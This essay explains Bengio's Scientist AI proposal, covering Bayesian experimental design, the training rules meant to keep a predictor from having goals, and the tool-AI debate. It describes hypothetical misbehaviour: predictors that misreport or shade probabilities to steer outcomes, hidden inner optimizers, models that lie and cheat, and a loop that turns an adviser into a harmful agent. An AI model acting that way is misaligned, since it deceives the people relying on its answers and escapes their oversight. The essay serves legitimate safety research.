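# Does choosing experiments give goals to a predictor that has none?

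## The design: a predictor, a selection rule and a human question

Experimental design is the branch of statistics about choosing which experiment to run. Some AI safety researchers, the best known being the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want to build powerful scientific AI around it. They hope to get the scientific benefits of advanced AI without building an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve goals. Their plan separates two jobs. A *predictor*, a learned model, only takes questions and returns probabilities. A *selector* uses those probabilities to choose an experiment, and in its simplest form it is a fixed formula that anyone can read. The *combined system* consists of the predictor, the selector and the means of running the chosen experiment. People who accept that the predictor has no goals still disagree about whether the combined system has any.

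### One cycle in a laboratory

A chemist has a catalyst that works for a few hours and then stops, and she wants to know why. Two explanations look plausible to her. An impurity in the feed gas may be poisoning the metal, or heat may be making the metal particles clump together, which chemists call sintering. Each explanation is a *hypothesis*. Before any new experiment the predictor gives each of them a probability of 0.5, and these starting probabilities are the *prior*. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

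She writes down a *candidate list* of three experiments that the lab could run tomorrow. In each one, a technician will check whether the catalyst is still active after a day. The predictor returns the chance that it is still active under poisoning and under sintering. The average of these two chances, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, is the *predictive probability*, the chance of that outcome for someone who does not know which hypothesis is true.

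| Candidate experiment | Chance of survival if poisoning | Chance of survival if sintering | Predictive probability of survival | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on purified gas | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| Run at a lower temperature | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.19 bits |
| Repeat yesterday's run | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 bits |

The selector picks the experiment with the highest number in the last column, so the technician runs the reactor on purified gas. The catalyst survives the day. Bayes' rule revises the probabilities by multiplying each one by the chance of the actual result under that hypothesis, then rescaling them to sum to one. Poisoning gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and sintering gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The result joins the lab's data, and these revised probabilities, called the *posterior*, become the prior for the next round.

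### Expected information gain

The last column of the table needs a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is Shannon entropy. For hypotheses with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Two hypotheses at 50–50 have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, and certainty has none. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy of the hypotheses now, minus the entropy one should expect them to have once the result is in. In the notation of Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field,

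$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid \xi)}\big[\,H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\,\big].$$

Here $\xi$ (xi) is the experiment, $\theta$ (theta) is whatever the experimenter wants to learn about, and $y$ is the outcome. $p(\theta)$ is the prior, and $p(\theta\mid y,\xi)$ is the posterior after seeing outcome $y$ of experiment $\xi$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its predictive probability $p(y\mid\xi)$. Whichever way the purified-gas run turns out, it leaves a 90–10 split in favour of one hypothesis, so the expected entropy afterwards is 0.47 bits and the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

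The score also equals the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the true hypothesis. An experiment therefore scores well when its outcome is hard to predict because the hypotheses disagree about it. Suppose the chemist added a fourth experiment that relied on a broken sensor, which reads "active" at random half the time. Its outcome would be as uncertain as possible, but knowing the true hypothesis would not help predict it, so the two uncertainties are equal and the score is zero.

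The score is an average over the possible results. It can't be negative, but a single result can still leave the lab less certain than before. In the second round, for example, the split is already 90–10. A repeat of the purified-gas run now scores 0.21 bits and the cooler run 0.07, so the formula picks the repeat. If the catalyst dies this time (an 18 per cent chance), the two hypotheses go back to 50–50.

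*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the rule to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 used information theory to compare experiments for cases where the purpose is simply to gain knowledge. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still defines the goal of the field as picking the design that maximizes expected information gain. Lindley's condition about the purpose matters because this score is the natural one only for somebody who wants to learn. Rainforth and colleagues treat it as the most common member of a large family, in which the experimenter writes down some utility $U(\xi,\theta,y)$ and the computer uses the same procedure, whatever the utility, to find the experiment with the highest expected value of $U$. They also point out that $\theta$ can be almost anything, such as a physical constant, the best setting of a machine or a future prediction. So before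 the computer can apply the formula, a human has to choose at least what to learn about and what to count as success.

### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put this machinery at the centre of Scientist AI, their research plan for advanced AI. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Booth (2025) reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* that LawZero had already raised nearly $30 million.

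A Scientist AI has two components, which together do the predictor's job. The world model generates theories that would explain the data so far, in proportion to their posterior probability. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. Their prior is less arbitrary than the chemist's 50–50. It favours short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable.

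Bengio and colleagues describe research as a loop in which scientists form several competing theories from data, design experiments to tell them apart, and add the new observations to the data. In their version, the Scientist AI holds the probability distribution over theories and proposes experiments that are informative in the sense defined above. Each proposal then goes through a *harm check*, in which the predictor estimates the probability that the experiment would do damage, and the system blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Humans run or simulate the remaining experiments and feed the results back. Because there are far more possible experiments in real science than anyone could list, Bengio and colleagues would replace the chemist's three-line list with a second neural network that learns to generate promising candidates.

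They think this can replace an agent partly because no step in the loop needs one. On their account, research consists of acquiring knowledge through experiments and analysing the data, and a good enough predictor supplies every number that the design step needs. They add that most research stays within one domain, where a specialized model may be enough, and cite protein structure prediction as a success that needed no agent.

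Bengio and colleagues hold that agency has three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. In their view, an AI needs all three to pose the risk of humans losing control of it, so removing one should remove most of that risk. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to output a probability. Each well-posed question has one correct probability given the data and the prior, so a perfectly trained predictor would have no freedom to slant its answer. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing, but a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not. The design depends on the assumption, stated in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's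 non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring that it unfold one way rather than another. The definition leaves open whether training can produce such a predictor.

Some critics question the science as well as the safety. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, written by a LawZero sceptic, argues that nobody can work out what causes what from passive data without either making causal assumptions or taking actions, and that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science. A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects, and the author answered that these don't get you very far. The objection seems right about a system that only reads, but it has less force against the 2025 cycle, which includes experiments. It also makes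 the selector necessary, because if the predictor needs interventions to learn causes, something has to choose them, and that choice will shape what happens in laboratories.

### Where the goals might be

One view is that the goals stay with the person who asks the question. Bengio took this position in a May 2023 blog post, which *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* quotes. Humans would ask the questions, including requests for suggested experiments, and decide what to do with the answers. The AI "would not have knowledge seeking as an explicit goal." The chemist's lab fits this description well, because she wanted to know about the catalyst, wrote the candidate list, and could check the selector's arithmetic by hand.

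The rival view is that the whole arrangement optimizes the world, whatever its designers call the parts. In each round, it predicts the consequences of each available action, ranks the actions by those consequences, takes the top one, and adjusts to what it observes. That is close to a textbook description of an agent. On this view, it makes no difference that separate components do the forecasting and the ranking.

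Bengio's 2023 sentence shows where the two views conflict. It is plausible as a statement about the predictor, but much harder to defend as a statement about a combined system that selects experiments using the formula for expected information gain, because that formula makes seeking knowledge an explicit goal. The goal may belong to the chemist, and the formula may only be a record of it, but that claim needs an argument.

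The version of Bengio's post *AI Scientists* now on his website compares the safest system to a theoretical physicist who never does an experiment. It calls the network that answers questions an "AI Agent", because people can use its answers to plan and act. Bengio and colleagues accept that even a pure question-answerer influences the world through the people who act on its answers, so one may view it as an indirect agent. They also explain how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an ordinary agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and putting the new observations into the next query. The experiment cycle works the same way, except that it asks a different question and involves humans when the experiments are run. Their involvement is optional. Rainforth and colleagues list the need to automate the running of experiments among the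 reasons to use these methods, and a robotic lab could execute the selector's choices without anyone reading them.

### Three separate questions

Much of the argument over Scientist AI runs together questions that can have different answers.

Whether the predictor has goals depends on what training produces. A predictor with goals could misreport probabilities to steer whoever relies on them, and even a selector with no goals of its own would pass that influence on.

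The combined system could have goals even if the predictor is flawless. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want any agency that a system needs to sit in the *scaffold*, the ordinary program code that calls the predictor and decides what to do with its answers, where people can audit it. They say that their guarantees about the predictor do not rule out its use inside an agentic system, and they leave the safety of such systems outside the scope of their argument. Their claim is narrower than "science does not need agents" and easier to defend.

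Whether the combined system has goals does not determine whether it is dangerous. A chess program has a goal and threatens nobody, while a predictor with no goals could give a weapon design to someone who asks for it. *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* makes roughly this complaint when it argues that leaving the goals with humans is little comfort if some humans have bad ones. In the chemist's lab, the formula gives no weight to the risk of a fire in the fume hood. If the most informative run were also the one most likely to start a fire, the formula would still rank it first, and only the harm check or the chemist would stop it.

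Danger is also a matter of degree. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a dangerous agent becomes more likely the more its training rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which those outcomes count, the tighter the feedback between the system and the world, and the more of the world that feedback passes through. The commenter presents this as common sense, not a finding, but it helps distinguish between systems that are all called agents. A fixed formula that looks one experiment ahead, with a chemist reading each proposal, would rank low by these criteria. A selector that developers train on the results of year-long research programmes in an automated lab would rank much higher, even with the same predictor.

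Bengio once based his case on avoiding agents, but Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with him, writes that he now believes developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. Wiblin adds that critics doubt the approach would be that solid in practice. Someone who holds Bengio's newer view can accept that the combined system has goals, but has to argue that people chose those goals and can inspect them.

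## How the predictor is trained to have no stake in outcomes

People can inspect the goals of a combined system only if the predictor inside it has no hidden goals. A learned model can acquire goals that nobody gave it, and Bengio's September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes two ways this happens to today's leading models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, and because people write in pursuit of goals, the models pick up those goals too. Developers then train them by trial and error, rewarding them for finishing tasks or pleasing human raters, and afterwards the models keep behaving as if they were still being rewarded.

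Bengio and colleagues wrote *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* to block both routes. They list requirements for a training process and argue that a process meeting them is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They don't supply a finished training algorithm.

### Separating claims from facts

Training starts from a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ observations, which stays fixed while training runs. The dataset records proven statements, direct measurements and the outputs of programs that have been run as facts. It records nearly everything else as a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place.

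In the chemist's lab, a reactor reading from Tuesday afternoon would count as a fact. A journal article's claim that sulphur poisons her catalyst would become "this article claimed in 2019 that sulphur poisons the catalyst", which is true even if sulphur does not poison it. A sentence like "I must not be shut down" would become evidence about whoever wrote it, and the predictor would have to explain the sentence instead of learning to continue it.

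Training on attributed records alone would produce an excellent model of what people say, but the chemist wants to know about sulphur. So whenever a record contains a claim, training must also include the claim itself as an unobserved variable, true or false, that may help explain why somebody made it. A second learned component, the *Explainer*, proposes these variables, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. The variable "sulphur poisons the catalyst" has to fit the article, the reactor logs and any rival articles together. Bengio and colleagues expect such shared facts to explain the data more compactly than a separate story for each utterance, so the predictor should learn to rely on them. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with the words "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on that text would start to say that the Earth is flat,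 whereas a predictor trained on attributed records would mostly learn more about the people who say so.

The expectation about shared facts is an assumption, and Bengio and colleagues say developers should test it in any real implementation. They also rule out the shortcut of starting the predictor from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

### One right answer and no reward for results

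The training objective $J$ is a score for how far a predictor $Q$ is from the right answers, and training tries to push it down. Bengio and colleagues require that

$$J(P_n) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n ,$$

where $P_n$ is the posterior, the result of updating the prior on the fixed dataset. So exactly one predictor gets a perfect score. If two predictors tied for first place, something other than the evidence would have to decide between them, and that could turn out to be their effect on the world. The posterior can still be wrong, because the data may be thin or the prior bad. Bengio and colleagues call it honest in the narrower sense that the data, the prior and the range of theories on offer fix every answer, and nobody's preferences about the results come into it.

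Even with a good target, the training process could reward a predictor for influencing outcomes. Requirement 3.36 of the paper therefore bans any signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The ban covers the objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice among *checkpoints* (copies of the network that developers save during training).

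The rule is easiest to break by accident when the lab chooses among checkpoints, which are saved copies of the predictor. Suppose the lab tries out ten copies for a month each and keeps the one whose forecasts came true most often. That copy may have forecast that a reactor would fail, and the reactor may have failed because technicians saw the forecast and stopped maintaining it. The lab would then be selecting for influence. Under the rule, the lab may compare copies only on the fixed data.

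Simulated consequences count as well as real ones, so developers can't get round the ban by scoring answers on their predicted effects. It also applies to good consequences. A predictor that developers had rewarded for preventing accidents would have a stake in outcomes, and might shade its probabilities to frighten people into being careful. (If the lab later observes what its predictor's answers led to, it may put those observations into a larger dataset for a new training run.)

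The predictor also has no stake in gaining knowledge. Fornasiere and colleagues describe two theories that fit all past observations equally well, and say that their system would average over the two and would not favour an experiment that could separate them. When the chemist's hypotheses stand at 50–50, a predictor of this kind returns its three survival probabilities and does nothing more. Any push to find out which hypothesis is true has to come from the chemist or the selector.

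#### The formal version

Bengio and colleagues also define the missing stake mathematically. They consider ways of rearranging possible futures that leave the past alone and preserve all prior probabilities. Swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss is a simple example. If $\sigma$ (sigma) is such a shuffle, a predictor is *consequence-invariant* when

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

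for every question $y$, context $x$ and shuffle $\sigma$. In words, it gives the same answer after one relabels the futures in both the question and the context. They prove that the posterior has this property. The proof takes a few lines, because a shuffle changes neither the data nor the prior, and Bayes' rule uses nothing else. A half-trained predictor will usually fail the test just by making lopsided errors, so they impose the symmetry on the training process instead. If a training step is likely to turn one predictor into another, it must be equally likely to turn the shuffled version of the first into the shuffled version of the second.

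In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and the predictor's forecast of each step influences that step. A predictor with a secret target at +5 could forecast "right" whenever the marker was below +5 and "left" whenever it was above, and the marker would drift to +5. The mirror image of this world is an allowed shuffle, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes right at +3 must push left equally hard at −3. Steering to +5 requires pushing right at both points, so the symmetry rules it out.

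A predictor could still steer the marker to 0, since the mirror image of 0 is 0. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say the protection's strength depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. This dependence seems a serious limit outside toy worlds, because it is hard to say what the mirror image of "the lab keeps its funding" would be. They also say the property would be hard to verify from a predictor's answers, and they leave the exact relation between the plain-language ban and the mathematical symmetry to future work.

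### Forecasting the effects of an answer

A predictor that people listen to will change things, and a good one should be able to predict how. The difficulty is to train this ability without rewarding its use. Bengio and colleagues do it by treating a released answer as an *intervention*, something that is set from outside, and they borrow the notation do(·) from the study of cause and effect. Write $\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x)$ for the answer that the scaffold actually releases to question $y$ in context $x$. Then

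$$Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

is the predicted probability of $y$ if the scaffold were to release the number $q$.

Intervening on an answer differs from ordinary conditioning on it. If the chemist learns that the predictor gave her catalyst a 0.9 chance of lasting the week, she can infer that the evidence for it was probably strong. She learns nothing about the evidence by imagining that somebody set the answer to 0.9, because setting it can change only what happens afterwards.

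Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the technicians hear 0.9, they relax and skip a filter change, and the catalyst has a 0.6 chance of lasting. If they hear 0.3, they change the filter, and the chance is 0.8. Training scores the predictor's estimates for these two hypothetical cases by how close they come to 0.6 and 0.8. The predictor gets no extra credit if the lab hears 0.3 and the catalyst survives. When training has to cover a longer chain of events that includes a released answer, Bengio and colleagues block any learning signal from passing back through that answer. Otherwise training could reduce the error on later events by adjusting the answer that influences them. The scaffold selects which number to release, including when more than one forecast would be self-fulfilling.

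The do(·) questions ask explicitly what happens when people hear the predictor's answers. This avoids a fair criticism of oracles built to answer as if unheard, which is that their forecasts must be less accurate because they describe a world in which nobody reads them. The harder problem is finding the right answers to these questions, because a fixed dataset contains little or no evidence about how people react to a predictor much better than any they have met. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of these hypothetical questions an open problem. Bengio and colleagues offer two partial remedies. They assume that future events run on the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so the predictor can reuse what it has learned about how people respond to forecasts. They also suggest staging small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.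 It is unknown whether lessons from staged cases would carry over to governments or stock traders reading the forecasts.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training starts from a harmless, randomly initialized network with no coherent behaviour and moves toward a target that Bengio and colleagues argue is honest. In practice, it stops somewhere in between, at an imperfect predictor, and their main theorem is about the chance that this predictor is dangerous.

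The designers first name a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. For each answer, the scaffold's harm check then compares the threshold with the predicted rise in the log-odds of $H$ from releasing the answer instead of withholding it. (The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.) A predictor counts as *dangerous* if, even with this check in place, running it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a permitted amount, compared with a system that never answers.

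Next, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their score on $J$, so that everything in a band is about equally far from the posterior. Two quantities then matter:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones in the worst band.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band.

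The theorem says that at every step of training

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

Suppose that before training, one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and that training raises the dangerous share of a band by a factor of at most 1,000. Then at most one in a million is dangerous in any band that training might end up in. The overall probability is an average over these bands, so it is also at most one in a million. If the starting share were one in a thousand, the same factor would give a bound of 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

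So the argument depends on the size of the two factors. The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes coordination. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that vets a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 badly misjudged replies per user, so the predictor would have to classify 10,000 harmful replies as safe. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues add that this figure only gives a sense of scale and that the theorem does not assume independence.

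Independence does nearly all the work in that number, though. One network makes all 10,000 judgements with the same weights. If a single flaw, such as a blind spot for dependence that builds up slowly, is enough to cause every one of the errors, then the relevant share is the share of networks with that flaw. It could be one in a hundred. An appendix to the paper deals with a version of this problem, using a finer bound for each band:

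$$\exp\big[\,K_B + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H - d_B \Psi_B\,\big].$$

Here $d_B$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and $\Psi_B$ measures how quickly dangerous predictors become rarer with each one. The other terms raise the bound, and they account for clues that training might accidentally pick up about where dangerous predictors lie, a skewed starting distribution, and the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. With a million dimensions, $\Psi_B = 0.001$ and the other terms adding up to 300, the bound is $e^{-700}$, which is effectively zero. If $\Psi_B$ is 0.0002 instead, the exponent becomes +100 and the bound is useless. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection can collapse if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the objective. A single shared blind spot might well be such a change.

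The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on the ban on consequence signals. Training that rewarded outcomes would select for predictors that are good at bringing them about, and could multiply a tiny dangerous share many times over. Without such rewards, training could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence, for instance if they happened to be easier for the optimizer to reach. Such coincidences are possible, so Bengio and colleagues have to assume that they stay limited.

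| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| An objective that rewards outcomes breaks the symmetry | Argued |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, assuming a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists |
| Both factors are small | Argued |
| With enough computing power, training approaches the posterior | Assumed |
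| The posterior, behind the harm check, is itself safe enough | Assumed |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says that under clearly stated conditions the chance of a dangerous result is extremely small. The paper says that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. Readers who distrust the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$ can use a weaker result, that a predictor trained for long enough becomes as safe as the posterior. This result needs only the last two rows of the table, but it offers no protection before the predictor reaches that point.

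Bengio and colleagues describe how their claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small could be refuted. Researchers could train many predictors, search for dangerous ones within a narrow band, and reject the claim if they found many. Failing to find many would not confirm it. Sampling randomly initialized networks would not help much either, because the important bands contain accurate predictors, which random initialization almost never produces. They leave the empirical work for later. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

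### Hidden optimizers and hidden knowledge

Training sometimes produces unintended abilities, and one of them could be an *inner optimizer*, a part of the network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that how a dangerous predictor arises does not affect the count. To cause serious harm, an inner optimizer would still have to produce a long run of coordinated errors, which is rare in every band. They add that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out.

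This reply is weaker than it looks, because an inner optimizer could generate thousands of coordinated errors from a single goal. It would not need memory to stay consistent if it answered every question by working from that goal. We therefore need to know how common such optimizers are among accurate networks, and we can't learn that by counting errors one at a time. There is some reason to hope that prediction is comparatively safe to train for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that developers are more likely to get a model to internalize a prediction objective than most other training goals, because prediction objectives are simple. That is a judgement about relative odds, and it doesn't give a value for $R_{\text{shell}}$.

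Another objection is that a network may represent information internally that it never outputs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the standard example, from Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a model that has learned to predict camera images predicts what the cameras will show even if somebody has tampered with them. This problem is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Wiblin presents Scientist AI as Bengio's way of dealing with it. Because every claim in the data has a matching true-or-false variable, the chemist can ask whether the catalyst is intact as well as what the sensor will read. The Explainer also writes out the intermediate statements behind an answer, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities.

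This works only for knowledge that the system can put into sentences. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hold beliefs that no sentence captures, and that an inner optimizer could go undetected there. They argue that it would either show up in the explanations or have to make coordinated errors. Assessing the second possibility still requires an estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$, even if the explanations are honest.

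A third worry is that a passive predictor could perform worse than systems that run experiments and look things up. Bengio and colleagues leave such activity to the scaffold or to people, and allow tools such as databases and simulations on three conditions. A tool call must help the predictor get closer to the right answer to the current question, the predictor may use the result only as information to condition on, and the calls must not train the predictor to steer the world. If a learned component chooses the calls, it should be judged by whether they lead to a better score on $J$.

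Laboratory experiments don't fit these conditions well. A calculation can bring the predictor closer to the posterior it should already have had, but the chemist's purified-gas run produces new evidence, which changes the correct posterior. The score $J$ measures distance from a fixed posterior. There is no obvious way to use it to decide which new evidence is worth collecting, so someone has to supply a different standard.

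### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers harm from misalignment within a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, meaning uncoordinated errors from too little data or computing power. Their definition of danger widens this exclusion because it uses the posterior to judge how much harm a predictor would cause. If the data contain no evidence that a new catalyst can ignite in air, the posterior gives a fire a low probability, the experiment passes the harm check, and the predictor that approved it still counts as safe.

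They also leave out:

- misuse by people who deliberately put an honest predictor to harmful ends;
- datasets or priors that somebody has engineered to push the posterior in a harmful direction;
- questions designed to trick the predictor, and instructions hidden in the text it reads;
- several predictors interacting with one another;
- the safety of agentic scaffolds built around the predictor.

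They also leave the choice of $H$ to the designers. They describe it as a very difficult question about values, and say that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The harm check assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may not be true in a lab, for example when a reactor is overheating and the technician is waiting to hear whether to vent it. Answers that each pass the check could still add up to an unacceptable risk, so anyone deploying the system has to verify separately that they don't.

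Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose the predictor as one of several layers of protection. In their design, ordinary software limits what the scaffold can reach, independent checks come before any consequential action, and a separate monitoring system receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, without querying the agent or changing its inputs.

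## How prediction and selection combine into a decision-maker

Even if training works and the predictor has no goals, the predictor and the selector together form what AI researchers call a *model-based planner*, a system that predicts the outcome of each available action, scores the predicted outcomes, and takes the action with the best expected score. It is a one-step planner because it predicts only one experiment ahead.

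### Two formulas side by side

Decision theory's standard rule for a rational agent is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o).$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is an outcome, $U(o)$ is a number for how good the outcome is, and $\arg\max$ means "the option that makes the expression largest". With its average written out, the selector's rule is

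$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{y} p(y\mid\xi)\,\big(H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta\mid y,\xi)]\big).$$

| Expected utility | Experiment selection | Where it comes from in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | Experiment $\xi$ | The candidate list |
| Outcome $o$ | Result $y$ | The reactor |
| Probability $P(o\mid a)$ | Probability $p(y\mid\xi)$ | The predictor |
| Utility $U(o)$ | Fall in entropy after result $y$ | The score the chemist adopted |
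| $\arg\max$ over actions | $\arg\max$ over experiments | The selector |

The fourth row looks like a mismatch. A utility normally measures how good a state of the world is, but the entropy term measures how certain the lab will be. One can rewrite the score to remove most of the difference. Give the lab a payoff of

$$U(\xi,\theta,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(\theta\mid y,\xi)}{p(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ is now the hypothesis that is actually true. The payoff is positive if the result raises the probability of the truth and negative if it lowers it. The purified-gas run always leaves a 90–10 split. Nine times in ten the split favours the true hypothesis, which pays $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits, and one time in ten it favours the false one, which costs 2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as the expected information gain. So the selector's rule is an ordinary expected-utility rule for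 somebody who wants to believe the truth.

The two versions can give different scores if the experiment changes what the question is about. Suppose the chemist asks whether a batch of catalyst will still be active on Friday, and the predictor's probability is 50%. She could test a sample, or she could dissolve the whole batch in acid. The acid would make her certain of the answer, so its score under the entropy formula is a full bit, even though she would have learned nothing about the catalyst. If the score instead compared her uncertainty just after adding the acid with her uncertainty after Friday's check, it would be zero. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists among the problems with question-answering AI that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer. The lab can avoid the problem by asking only about facts that its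 experiments can't alter, provided someone recognizes the need to do so.

One might object that the comparison proves too much, because a spreadsheet that finds the cheapest flight has the same form. That is true, and it means the form alone can't show that a system is dangerous. It does show something about how the system works. People can describe almost any behaviour as maximizing some utility if they choose the utility afterwards. The chemist's selector doesn't need that kind of charity, because the predicted outcomes and their scores are in the program, and changing them changes the experiment. (Formal tests of agency look for this kind of dependence.)

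### The same predictions with different goals

This example compares three versions of the same test, again with invented numbers. In experiment A, the technician only partly purifies the gas. Experiment B is the original purified-gas run. In experiment C, he purifies the gas and also runs the reactor much hotter, which would ruin a sintering catalyst almost at once. Harsh conditions often distinguish well between hypotheses, but they can also start fires.

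| Experiment | Chance of survival if poisoning | Chance of survival if sintering | Expected information gain | Chance of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: partly purified gas | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.029 bits | 0.001 |
| B: purified gas | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.531 bits | 0.01 |
| C: purified gas, very hot | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.919 bits | 0.2 |

With the hypotheses at 50–50, a selector that maximizes information gain picks C. It has a one-in-five chance of burning down the fume hood, but fire doesn't appear in the score. The chemist can put it there by subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ (lambda) bits per unit of harm probability:

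$$\text{score} = \text{expected information gain} - \lambda \times \text{chance of fire}.$$

B and C tie when $0.919 - 0.2\lambda = 0.531 - 0.01\lambda$, which gives $\lambda \approx 2.04$. The selector runs C below that value and B above it. At 2.04, the lab treats a fire that is certain to happen as about as bad as losing two bits of information. The chemist can't learn from any amount of data about catalysts whether that penalty is right, so the predictor can't supply it.

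The selector's choice also depends on how she writes the safety rule, even when each version is meant to make the system very careful about fires. If the list contains only these three experiments, A overtakes B at a $\lambda$ of about 55.8, when both scores are already negative. If she adds the option of running nothing, which scores zero, the selector stops experimenting once $\lambda$ passes 53.1 and never picks A at any penalty. A harm check with a threshold of 0.005 instead blocks B and C, so the selector picks A, even though that experiment is nearly useless.

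Now suppose the score changes but all the predictor's numbers stay the same. At 50–50, the catalyst has a 0.5 chance of surviving each of the three runs. A surviving catalyst would make 50 grams of product in A, 20 grams in B and 5 grams in C.

| What the selector maximizes | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.029 | 0.531 | 0.919 | C |
| Information gain with $\lambda = 5$ | 0.024 | 0.481 | −0.081 | B |
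| Expected grams of product | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | A |
| Chance of fire | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.2 | C |

The predictor gives the same answers in every row, and it would give them to a chemist, a plant manager or an arsonist. We therefore can't infer from its lack of goals what the lab will end up pursuing. The safety officer and the arsonist would even use the same column of the first table, the officer to minimize the value and the arsonist to maximize it.

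A pure information-seeker and an arsonist both run C, so people can't tell them apart by the choice alone, but they can do so quickly by reading the program. This is an advantage of a fixed selector over a trained agent, whose goals people have to infer from its behavior.

### The argument over tool AI

People were arguing about planners that only give advice well before anyone proposed Scientist AI. In an email exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a powerful AI modelled on Google Maps. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sketched a program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes and reports the winner. Adapted to the chemist's lab, it looks like this:

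```
for each experiment on the candidate list:
    ask the predictor how likely each result is
    work out the expected score
pick the experiment with the highest score
show it to the chemist
```

The programmer Jaan Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to it. His example repeatedly queries the system for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends them. Karnofsky conceded that a short loop could "probably though not definitely" turn the adviser into an agent, but he doubted that a program limited to sending packets could achieve as much as a well-funded human. He worried more about someone using the advice to take over the world.

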